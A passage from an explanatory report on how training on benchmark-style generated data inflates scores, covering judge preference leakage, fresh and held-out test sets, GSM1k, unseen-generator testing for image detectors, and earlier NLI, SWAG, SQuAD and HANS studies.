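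Gill and colleagues suggest that generated items may contain systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human-written ones. The generated CondaQA questions were also noticeably shorter. They also suggest that their prompts, which split the writing task into small steps to make the items valid, may have made the items easier. Whatever the cause, training on items like these gives a model practice on an easier version of the task, and a reviewer who checks the items against the guidelines may well approve them.

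A model's connection to the generator is at best a partial explanation for how its results changed between the human and generated questions. GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as the generator, went from last place on the human CondaQA questions to first on the generated ones. But GPT-4 Turbo, the generator itself, dropped from second to fourth, and Llama had the largest gain on DROP.

### When the generator, the trained model and the judge are related

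Whether models belong to the same family matters more when a language model also grades the answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that such judges tend to favour their own answers and those of other models in their family. A judge may also give its own answers high marks because they are better, so the paper compares each judge's scores with an independent judge's.

Training can extend this favouritism to a model from another family. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues define the problem as a judge giving a "student" model an inflated score because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. They gave 30,000 prompts to each of three generators, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each generator's answers. Using base models reduced the chance that the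 students had already learned from another company's chatbot. The three generators then acted as judges and compared the students' answers on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own generator is the judge. The researchers calculate it for a pair of students and their two generators. For each student, they average the win rates from the two judges, then calculate how far the win rate from its own generator is above that average, as a percentage of the average. The score is the average of the two students' results. For example, if each student won 60% of comparisons judged by its own generator and 40% of those judged by the other, the score would be (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

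The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4% and 21.9%, and the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored −0.1% and 1.7%, essentially no leakage. Every high score involved Gemini, so leakage may depend on how distinctive a generator's answers are. Three generators are too few to show how common leakage is.

The researchers also varied the relationship between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

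| Relationship of the generator to the judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then used on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then used on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias survived almost intact when the generator had itself been trained on the judge's answers, so a training report that names only the immediate generator can leave out the dataset's connection to the judge. Mixing in other data reduced leakage but revealed no safe threshold, and the score rose with the share of answers that came from a model related to the judge.

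Li and colleagues found leakage of only 5.2% when they used DPO, which they take as a sign that training on preference pairs carries less risk. But in that experiment the generators only chose between the student's own answers, so the students had little chance to copy the generators' wording. The result is weak evidence that the risk is also low when another model writes the answers in the pairs.

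Style seems to account for much of the effect. A small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the students had kept traces of their generators. The judges, however, were close to chance at recognising their own students' answers. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini models fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But in a separate test on human-labelled pairs, paraphrasing did not reduce the judge's bias, so it is not a reliable fix.

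A benchmark's recipe includes its judge, the model that grades the answers. A developer who trains a model on the judge's own answers can therefore raise that model's score without using any of the benchmark's prompts.

### Tests that found no family advantage

Two recent programming benchmark papers tested whether generated items favour models related to the generator, and neither found that they do. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to write about 600 code-completion items each. They tested nine newer models and used a regression to check whether a model was more likely to pass items from its own family's generator, controlling for the model, the generator, the programming language and the type and length of the task. The same-family effect was small and not statistically significant. The models also ranked in nearly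 the same order on each generator's items, with rank correlations of at least 0.91, where 1 means an identical order.

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, tested for bias by rebuilding a benchmark. Their pipeline writes specifications for web applications, along with functional tests and attacks that check whether a model's code is secure. They made 40 scenarios with GPT-5 in charge and another 40 with Gemini 3 Pro in charge, and the two sets of supporting models didn't overlap either. Rank correlations between the two versions were 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was also secure. The researchers then used six models that had helped to build neither version to estimate how scores on one should translate into scores on the other. The models that had built a version did not do systematically better on it than this estimate predicted.

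These are good reasons not to assume that every generator favours models from its own family. The high rank correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because one of the nine models could rise from third place to first and the correlation would still be 0.95. The regression and the comparison with neutral models are more direct tests, although six neutral models are too few to rule out a small bias.

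The findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues or Li and colleagues. Both programming benchmarks score code by running it, so no judge can reward a familiar style. Running the code also helped their makers catch faulty items during construction. That should limit the kind of shared answer-key errors that gave models most of their advantage in *Silencer*. The DevBench generators are also older than the models tested, and Li and colleagues found little leakage between distant members of a model family.

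A null result on family favouritism is also weak evidence about the effects of training on data made with the recipe. The tests measure whether a model has an advantage on items written by models from its own family. They don't compare a model's performance before and after training on thousands of new items from the same recipe, and developers can train a model from any family this way.

The statistical tests could miss even a large gain of this kind. Suppose a developer trained a model on new DevBench items from all three generators, and its pass rate rose by ten points on each generator's items. In the regression, the gain would count as part of the model's general ability, because the regression adjusts for differences between models. The same-family effect could stay near zero, and the three rankings would still agree because the model would move up in all of them.

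Rebuilding a benchmark with other models also can't show whether a model has learned patterns that come from the unchanged parts of the recipe. Von Arx and colleagues suggest that their pipeline could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained that way might learn patterns common to both sets of scenarios, such as the kinds of attack the pipeline tends to include. Its scores would then rise on both versions, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

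## Measuring the effect with fresh items and held-out generators

To measure recipe overfitting, an evaluator tests a model before and after the suspect training, both on items made with the benchmark's recipe and on items made another way. This takes three sets of items:

- the benchmark's original test items
- *fresh items*, which someone makes with the same recipe after the model was trained
- items from a *held-out recipe*, a different way of testing the same skill that played no part in making the training data

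The most common held-out recipe changes only the item generator. It uses a *held-out generator*, meaning one whose output none of the tested models has trained on.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep one copy of the model from just before the suspect training and one from just after.
2. Build the fresh and held-out sets and check their answers before looking at any scores.
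3. Run both copies on all three sets with the same prompts, settings and grader.
4. Subtract each "before" score from the matching "after" score.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) shows a good way to do the third step. The researchers ran the original and the further-trained model on the same tasks, with the same prompts, limits and surrounding software, then took the difference in score on each task. This removes the noise from some tasks being harder than others.

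Suppose the scores for the baker benchmark came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Original items | Fresh items | Held-out recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| After training | 85 | 82 | 61 |
| Gain | 25 | 22 | 6 |

If G stands for a gain, the gain on the original items splits like this:

G_original = (G_original − G_fresh) + (G_fresh − G_held-out) + G_held-out

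25 = 3 + 16 + 6

The 3 item-specific points appear only on the original items, so they probably come from memorising. The 16 recipe-specific points are the recipe overfitting. They extend to any item the recipe produces but disappear on other tests of the same skill. The remaining 6 points are the transferred gain.

An evaluator who had only the fresh items would see 85 on the old items and 82 on the new ones, and would correctly conclude that the model had memorised very little. But this comparison would not explain the 16 points, because a model that has learned to skip the sentence before the question does just as well on a new plumber problem as on an old baker problem. Fresh items can therefore detect memorising, but not whether a model has learned the recipe.

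The three parts always add up, because the formula is only arithmetic. They can be read as memorising, overfitting and transfer only if the fresh items are as hard as the originals and a real improvement in the skill raises the held-out and original scores by about the same amount.

### The split in a real experiment

The MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues comes close to this design, and they ran a similar one on MBPP. The half of each benchmark that they left out of training can stand in for fresh items, and a related benchmark for the held-out recipe: the detective puzzles for MuSR and HumanEval for MBPP. Applying the formula to their results gives:

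| Training data | Total gain | Item-specific | Recipe-specific | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of MuSR items | 21.9 | 0.6 | 21.9 | −0.6 |
| Exact copies of MBPP items | 16.6 | 14.2 | 8.5 | −6.1 |
| Semantic duplicates of MBPP items | 8.7 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 11.7 |

Training on copies of MuSR items taught the model almost nothing specific to those items, but most of the gain from copies of MBPP items came from memorising them. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items helped more on HumanEval than on MBPP, so training on material close to a benchmark can improve the broader skill it tests.

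A negative part means only that one set moved more than another. Some of that movement is noise. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the loss of 6.1 could easily be chance, and the gain of 11.7 is only a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. The MuSR row is weak evidence because, as mentioned, the model was near chance on the detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend choosing a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

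They also ran a control, training one copy of each model on 10,000 ordinary examples and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by MuSR duplicates. The ordinary examples alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the untouched half of MuSR by 7.8 points, and the duplicates added another 9.9. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 17.7 points to the duplicates. Olmo 3's control copy got worse late in training, which accounts for part of the 11.4-point difference between its two copies. A developer with the resources should therefore do a control run of the same length without the suspect data and subtract its gain.

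### GSM1k, a rebuilt GSM8K

Outsiders usually have only the finished model, so they can't calculate a gain, but they can compare its scores on original and fresh items. The best-known such comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, by Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024). They paid people to write GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps.

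The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard, and the researchers checked this in several ways:

- They asked other people to solve each problem without seeing the answer, and discarded it if the two answers differed. Only 1,419 of 2,108 problems survived.
- They dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.
- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked for the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance.
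- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. On average these people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between the sets.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems.

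Memorising the test problems explains only part of the drop in score. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, which should be higher if the model had seen them. This probability correlated only modestly with the drop (rank correlation 0.36). One of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, assigned the test problems a relatively low probability. Its developers used a reward model trained on synthetic data, which Zhang and colleagues suspect passed on GSM8K's reasoning patterns but not the problems themselves. The researchers also suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose the version of a model that scored best on it.

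The last two explanations complicate the split. A rebuilt benchmark never follows the original recipe perfectly, so a model can learn habits of GSM8K's writers that GSM1k's writers don't share, and a gap between its scores on the two sets may include some recipe overfitting. But the leading models could still be overfitting to the recipe even though they show little or no gap, because people who write problems after reading GSM8K examples will reproduce much of its recipe.

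Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (*ConStat*, 2024) criticise GSM1k for lacking a statistical test and suggest that slight differences between GSM1k and GSM8K could explain part of the drop. Their own test corrected for difficulty and used fresh items written by GPT-4 Turbo. It still estimated that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was inflated by 8.25 points, with a lower bound of about 4.5. Results from both sets of fresh items, which were built separately, therefore suggest that the model's GSM8K score is inflated.

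GSM1k is no longer very useful for testing new models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which ranked models on it, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025, and its top five models all scored above 95%. The questions and answers are now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face.

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems with their answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base could write out 0.8%. Giving ERNIE no credit for those problems cuts its GSM8K score from 91.21 to 17.21. The lower score doesn't measure ERNIE's arithmetic ability, since the model might well solve many of the leaked problems if it had never seen them. Only testing it on fresh items could settle that.

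### Building a held-out recipe

A held-out recipe should change the parts that a model could exploit and leave the skill alone. For the baker benchmark the changes might be:

| Part changed | New version | What a fall in score suggests the model relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Generator family | People, or a model from another developer, write the problems | The old generator's wording and habits |
| Instructions | "Include a fact nobody needs" replaces the request for a spare number | The kind of distraction |
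| Template | The spare number opens the problem | Its fixed position |
| Error type | The rejected answer contains a slip in multiplication | The habit of adding the oven's age |
| Prompt source | Problems about rainfall or football | Everyday jobs as a topic |
| Grader | A person reads the whole response | The answer format |

Researchers have tested several of these changes separately. Kumarappan and colleagues changed only the generator in DevBench, giving all three models the same structured prompts. *RTL-BenchMT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the wording of tasks in which models write code for computer chips. Scale AI changed the grader by having people, rather than the program used in the GSM1k paper, pick out each model's final answer for its leaderboard. Scores rose, and Claude 3 Opus gained a lot because it had been giving right answers in the wrong format. IFBench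 uses constraints held out from training, and experiments with HANS, an older language test, withheld whole templates.

*RTL-BenchMT* counts a model as overfitted on a task if it passes with the original wording and fails with the new one. But a model with a 50% chance of passing each version would do this 25% of the time by chance alone. Subtracting the number of opposite cases, where the model fails the original and passes the new version, corrects for this.

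Changing every part of the recipe at once gives the best estimate of the transferred gain. If the held-out recipe shares any part with the original, the model can still exploit that part, and the transferred gain will look too large. Changing one part at a time helps locate the problem, but it can miss a model that has two cues for the same thing. In the baker problems, the spare number always comes just before the question and is nearly always an age. The score may not fall if an evaluator moves the number but keeps it as an age, or leaves it in place but makes it a price. It falls only when both change. It therefore makes sense to change everything first and, if the score falls, restore one part at a time to see which ones bring it back.

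An evaluator who changes too much ends up with a set that tests something else. Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another set of math problems, and found that Phi-2 scored 39.5 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted. But MathQA is multiple choice, and the model had to choose an option immediately, whereas on GSM8K it could work through the problem first. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference produced the gap, because the Phi models are small and their training concentrated on reasoning, so most of the 39.5 points may have nothing to do with overfitting.

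### Unseen generators in image detection

Researchers train detectors for AI-generated images and text on the output of particular generators, but people will use them on the output of others, including some that don't exist yet. Testing on unseen generators therefore became a standard part of this research.

The early study *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained a detector on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. It then tested the detector on images from ProGAN and ten other generators. Detectors in previous work had often done little better than chance on a new generator, but this one did well on most of the new generators. The study also tried blurring and compressing half of the training images at random. The table shows average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated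 images above real ones (chance is 50).

| Test generator | Ordinary training images | Blurred and compressed training images |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (used in training) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| SAN | 93.6 | 63.9 |
| DeepFake | 98.2 | 66.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 90.1 | 90.8 |

The ProGAN row shows no sign of weakness. The conclusion also depends on which held-out generator is used. Blurring and compression would seem very effective to an evaluator who had only GauGAN and very harmful to one who had only DeepFake, while the average hardly changed.

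The good results did not last as generators changed. *AIGI-26* (2026) tested 15 published detectors, without retraining them, on images from 26 modern generators. Most performed close to chance, and none had an average precision above 59.2%. Three missed at least 99.8% of the generated images. A detector that works on unseen generators now can still fail on later ones, and the same is presumably true of a reward model.

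*SciFigDetect* (2026) used a stricter design, training detectors of fake scientific figures on one generator's output and testing them on another's. A detector called Effort scored 97.57% on figures from Nano Banana, the generator it had trained on, and 28.40% on figures from GPT. After training on figures from both, it averaged 95.58%, but this no longer tested it on an unseen generator.

With more than two generators, this becomes *leave-one-generator-out* testing. A developer with preference pairs from five generators trains five reward models, each on the pairs from four generators, and tests each model on pairs from the generator left out. DevBench's items would suit this design because they come from three generators in almost equal shares. The method has two drawbacks. The five models share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent. The reward model the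 developer releases has probably trained on all five generators, so testing it on an unseen generator requires a sixth.

### How many generators are enough

An average over several generators can hide big differences between them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a detector with an average accuracy of 96.6% over 21 generators. It was at least 99% accurate on 18 of them, so it averaged only around 80% on the other three if each generator counts equally. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested retrained detectors on 33 generators absent from the training data. One detector, FOX, scored 99.8% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 72.9% on images from GPT-Image-1.5.

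An evaluator who wants to make a claim about generators in general therefore has to treat the generators as a sample, just like the items. With G generators and n items from each, the variance of the average gain is roughly

σ_G² / G + σ_I² / (G × n)

where σ_G is how much the true gain varies between generators and σ_I is how much results vary between items from the same generator. Writing more items shrinks only the second term. Even with a million items from each, the first term stays the same.

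Suppose a model gains 14, 9, 5, 2 and 0 points on five held-out generators (invented numbers), for an average of 6. Each generator wrote 1,000 items, and training changed whether the model answered correctly on a fifth of them. Counting only the uncertainty from the 5,000 items gives a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 7.2 points, which excludes zero. But the gains also vary between generators, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Treating them as a sample of five gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 13, which includes zero.

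The table shows how the margin of error shrinks with more generators if the standard deviation stays at 5.6:

| Generators | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±50 |
| 3 | ±14 |
| 5 | ±7 |
| 10 | ±4 |
| 20 | ±2.6 |

Two or three held-out generators are almost useless for estimating an average gain, and five are a bare minimum unless the gains are very similar across generators. A bad failure on a single generator is still enough to refute a claim that the gain transfers everywhere, but passing on one is much weaker evidence for that claim.

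A common way to calculate such intervals is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the average. The Nemotron paper resampled tasks 10,000 times. Resampling tasks is right for a claim about similar tasks, but a claim about new generators requires resampling the generators first and then the items within each. With only a few generators, the intervals still tend to be too narrow, so the evaluator should also publish the result for every generator. All these calculations assume that the generators are independent, but three models from one company probably count as fewer than three independent generators.

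### When a held-out set misleads

A generator from another company may still be related to the one used in training. The leakage experiments showed that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's style. Wang and Zhang's eleven image generators came from many research groups, but all built images using similar operations, which may be why a detector trained on one could recognise so many of the others. When generators are related, the transferred gain looks too large. To reduce this risk, an evaluator can check what each generator was trained on and include at least one set written by people. For preference pairs, the evaluator can also test directly for shared style cues by training a small classifier to pick the chosen answer in the suspect training pairs without seeing the prompts, then running it on the held-out pairs. If it scores well above 50%, the held-out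 set probably shares a style cue with the training data.

Automatic pipelines make this problem easy to overlook. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) expanded their benchmark from 120 to 240 business tasks in under two days. Von Arx and colleagues can produce a new security task in under two hours for less than $4, plus about 15 minutes of human checking. Both pipelines are good sources of fresh items, but every agent in the GDPevo pipeline runs on GPT-5.5, so its new tasks don't come from a held-out generator.

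Sometimes the held-out set is harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared scores on 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with scores on MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops could be a sign of overfitting, as the paper suggests, but similar drops in two models from different companies would also happen if the alterations had made the tasks harder.

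The control is to test *reference models* that never trained on the recipe. If they fall just as far, the held-out set is harder. Dekoninck and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test:

1. Score a group of reference models on both the original and the comparison set.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a model's original score from its comparison score.
3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's original score.
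4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, which predicts 37% on the original benchmark. The model actually scores 72% there, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. They calculate the uncertainty by resampling both the items and the reference models. In a trial on models they deliberately contaminated, the test detected 98.4% of those that did worse on new items from the same distribution.

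Subtracting a model's score from before the suspect training corrects for a held-out set that is harder by a fixed amount. Reference models are still useful because scores on the held-out set may also rise less when a model really improves. Suppose general mathematics training, with no baker problems, raises the reference models' scores by 10 points on the original benchmark and 8 on the held-out set. In the invented example, the 6-point held-out gain would be equivalent to about 7.5 points on the original benchmark, and the recipe-specific part of the gain would shrink from 16 points to 14.5.

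Suitable reference models are hard to find because most developers don't disclose their training data. Models whose training data predates the benchmark are safe to use but often too weak. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, solve so few school problems that their similar scores on GSM8K and GSM1k are weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard for a strong model. Open models with public training data are a better choice. If a reference model was trained on undisclosed data made with the recipe, the test by Dekoninck and colleagues may miss overfitting, but it is also less likely to wrongly flag a model. Another option is to give every model the same training on data made with the recipe before comparing them.

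Mislabelled items make real gains look smaller. If the chosen and rejected answers are swapped in 10% of held-out pairs, a model that improves by 10 points will appear to improve by only 8, because each improvement on a swapped pair counts as a new mistake. The missing 2 points will look like recipe overfitting. Bad items can be common. In the checks on GSM1k, the second round of solving removed about a third of the problems. A program should test the answers where possible. For example, Von Arx and colleagues accept a test attack only if it succeeds on a vulnerable version of an application and fails on a repaired one.

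*RTL-BenchMT* looks for faulty items among those that many different models fail. In one such item, the tests required a chip component to be called "TopModule", but the task never mentioned the name. An evaluator who uses this method should apply it to all three sets, because cleaning only the held-out set would raise its scores and hide overfitting.

A gain can also look small because the model's score was already high. If training multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by 1.7, a model that starts at 60% rises to about 72%, but one that starts at 95% rises only to 97%. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the top five models scored between 95.1% and 96.6%, each with a margin of error of more than a point, so GSM1k could barely separate them. Gains are also hard to see when scores are near chance, because a model can improve and still fail nearly every item.

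The remedy is to choose items of medium difficulty in advance. Zhou and colleagues accept a group of tasks only if their test agent scores roughly 40% to 60% before learning, stays below 80% afterwards, and improves by about 10 to 30 points. The improvement requirement suits their goal of comparing how well agents learn, but it would distort a measurement of transferred gain because it removes the tasks on which training made no difference. To measure transferred gain, the evaluator should select items using other models' scores and ignore the gain.

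A test set is no longer held out once developers can train on it. Scale AI at first published only 50 GSM1k problems, but to test closed models it still had to send the questions to their developers' servers. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept in reserve some problems that had passed every check. If a model later does better on the problems that were sent out than on the reserved ones, the sent problems may have leaked. The researchers also promised to release the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

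Publishing a held-out set doesn't invalidate earlier results, since a model finished before the release can't have trained on it. For later models, the set is just another public benchmark whose recipe is as easy to copy as the original's. A private set can also become less reliable if a developer repeatedly tests on it and releases whichever version of a model scores best. The evaluator should limit how often each developer can use the set, record the date of every run, and have a new generator ready for the next round.

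## What earlier language tests showed when their recipes were trained on

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers turned several tests of language understanding into training data and measured how far the gains carried over to other tests. Their models were much weaker than today's, so the exact size of the gains is a poor guide to current models. But the researchers knew what each model had trained on, which outsiders now rarely know, and some tested their models on recipes left out of training.

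### SNLI: one recipe for training and testing

Many of these tests concerned natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). For SNLI, a large and widely used NLI dataset, crowdworkers read an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. SNLI's makers then split the items into a training set and a test set, as was normal practice, so both came from the same recipe.

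In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34.3%, but it scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored about 53%, against 35% for guessing.

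Many of the clues probably came from the instructions. Workers had to write many sentences quickly and seem to have relied on a few tricks. To contradict a caption, they often added a word like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or purpose, and to write an entailed one, they replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions gave an example caption about two dogs running through a field, with a sample entailed hypothesis that mentioned animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly linked to entailment in the dataset.

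The researchers then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its models. The hard score may understate the model's ability, though. The wording of every hard item led the classifier to a wrong label, so a model that uses wording at all will tend to lose points there. On items with no such clues, the model would probably score between its easy and hard scores.

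*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites an earlier finding that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets, so SNLI was not unusual. But a hypothesis-only model can also score close to a model that sees both sentences because the test items are very hard. In the last two rounds of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a later benchmark, the full model scored about 43% and the hypothesis-only model about 42%. The paper attributes the small gap to the difficulty of the items, because the same training data had brought the full model to 86% on MultiNLI.

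### SWAG, HellaSwag and adversarial filtering

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove such clues automatically. SWAG has 113,000 questions, each with the start of a scene from a video caption and four possible endings. The right ending is normally the real next caption, and a small language model wrote the wrong ones. To stop models from recognising the wrong endings by their style, the researchers invented *adversarial filtering*:

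1. Have the generator write 1,023 wrong endings for each scene, and start with nine of them.
2. Split the scenes at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a filter model on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the smaller part, find wrong endings that the filter model spots easily, and replace two per scene with unused ones that look more real to it.
5. Repeat with a new random split until the filter model's accuracy stops falling.
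6. Show the surviving endings to crowdworkers, and drop any that are gibberish or that they prefer to the real one.

The filter combined four small models that used features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. The best model then available scored 59.2% on the finished benchmark, while people scored 88%. Even so, Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle clues probably remained, since the filter had checked only for style. One sign of this was that a model that saw only the endings scored about 43%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

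Later that year, Google released BERT, a much stronger language model, which scored 86.7% after training on SWAG's own training set. In a follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on damaged versions of the questions. It still scored 74.8% when they removed the scene, leaving only the endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. Common sense might account for part of the 74.8%, because some wrong endings are absurd in any scene, but it is a less likely explanation for the score on shuffled words.

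The researchers traced the problem to SWAG's generator. They reran adversarial filtering with BERT as the filter, and BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75% on endings from the old generator but fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a stronger generator. Filtering can only choose among the endings a generator writes, so it can't remove a style they all share.

HellaSwag used GPT as the generator, BERT as the filter, and longer passages, many of them from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% on it. BERT scored 47.3% even after training on HellaSwag's own training set, and 34.6% when trained on SWAG instead.

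BERT scored 34.6% on HellaSwag's validation questions after training on SWAG and 46.7% after training on HellaSwag itself, which are about 10 and 22 points above chance. This comparison is fairer than one with BERT's 86.7% on SWAG, because HellaSwag's makers had picked wrong endings that fooled BERT. On questions from how-to articles, which SWAG doesn't include, the SWAG-trained model scored only 28%.

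Transfer was better in the other direction. A model trained on HellaSwag scored 69% on SWAG's movie descriptions, which HellaSwag doesn't include. The model may have learned more common sense from the harder questions, or training on GPT's endings may have made the older generator's cruder ones easy to detect.

Adversarial filtering also works less well against models stronger than the filter. When the researchers used a smaller version of BERT as the filter, the larger version scored 63% on the resulting test. They proposed rebuilding the benchmark each time models solved it, using the best available generator and filter.

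### Adversarial SQuAD: training on the attack

SNLI and SWAG came with training sets. Other researchers built *challenge sets*, meant only to test for a known weakness, and some then tried training on them.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built a challenge set from SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a run of words from the paragraph. Their method, AddSent, adds a distractor, which is a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it:

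1. Change key words in the question so that it asks about something else. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Take a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
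4. Have crowdworkers fix the grammar, then put the sentence at the end of the paragraph.

The researchers measured performance by F1, a word-matching score out of 100 like the one for DROP. Across 16 models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell by only 3.4 points when the researchers picked one distractor at random for each paragraph.

Jia and Liang then used the first three steps to add a distractor to every SQuAD training example, and retrained the BiDAF model on the original and altered examples together. They also wrote a variant of the attack, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses a different list of fake answers.

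| Test | F1, trained on SQuAD alone | F1, trained on SQuAD and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on examples made with the AddSent recipe nearly restored the model's performance on AddSent, but two superficial changes to the test undid most of the gain. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of each passage and reject the usual fake answers.

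In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) repeated the experiment with a stronger model and tested the two changes separately. They also made a more varied training set by putting the distractor in a random place and drawing its fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the same type. The table shows F1 scores.

| Training data | AddSent | Distractor at the start | Distractor in a random place | AddSentMod |
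|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5. Training on the varied set removed both weaknesses and lowered the score on AddSent itself by less than 3 points. The bottom row is good evidence that the model no longer relied on the distractor's position or on a fixed list of answers. But because every attack in the table alters the question by the same rules, the row is weak evidence that the model could resist a different kind of distractor.

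### HANS: training on the templates

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models used the shortcut of answering "entailed" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage this. They found 2,158 examples in its training set that fit the rule and only 261 that contradict it.

The HANS challenge set tests whether a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. It has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. This shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half, as when the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor." After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS it scored about 98% where the shortcut works and 12% where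 it fails, though guessing would score 50%.

The researchers then added 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates to the training data. BERT's score rose to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed. To find out whether it had only memorised the templates, they trained five more copies, each on 24 of the templates, and tested each copy on the six it had not seen. Every template was left out once. Here are some of the results:

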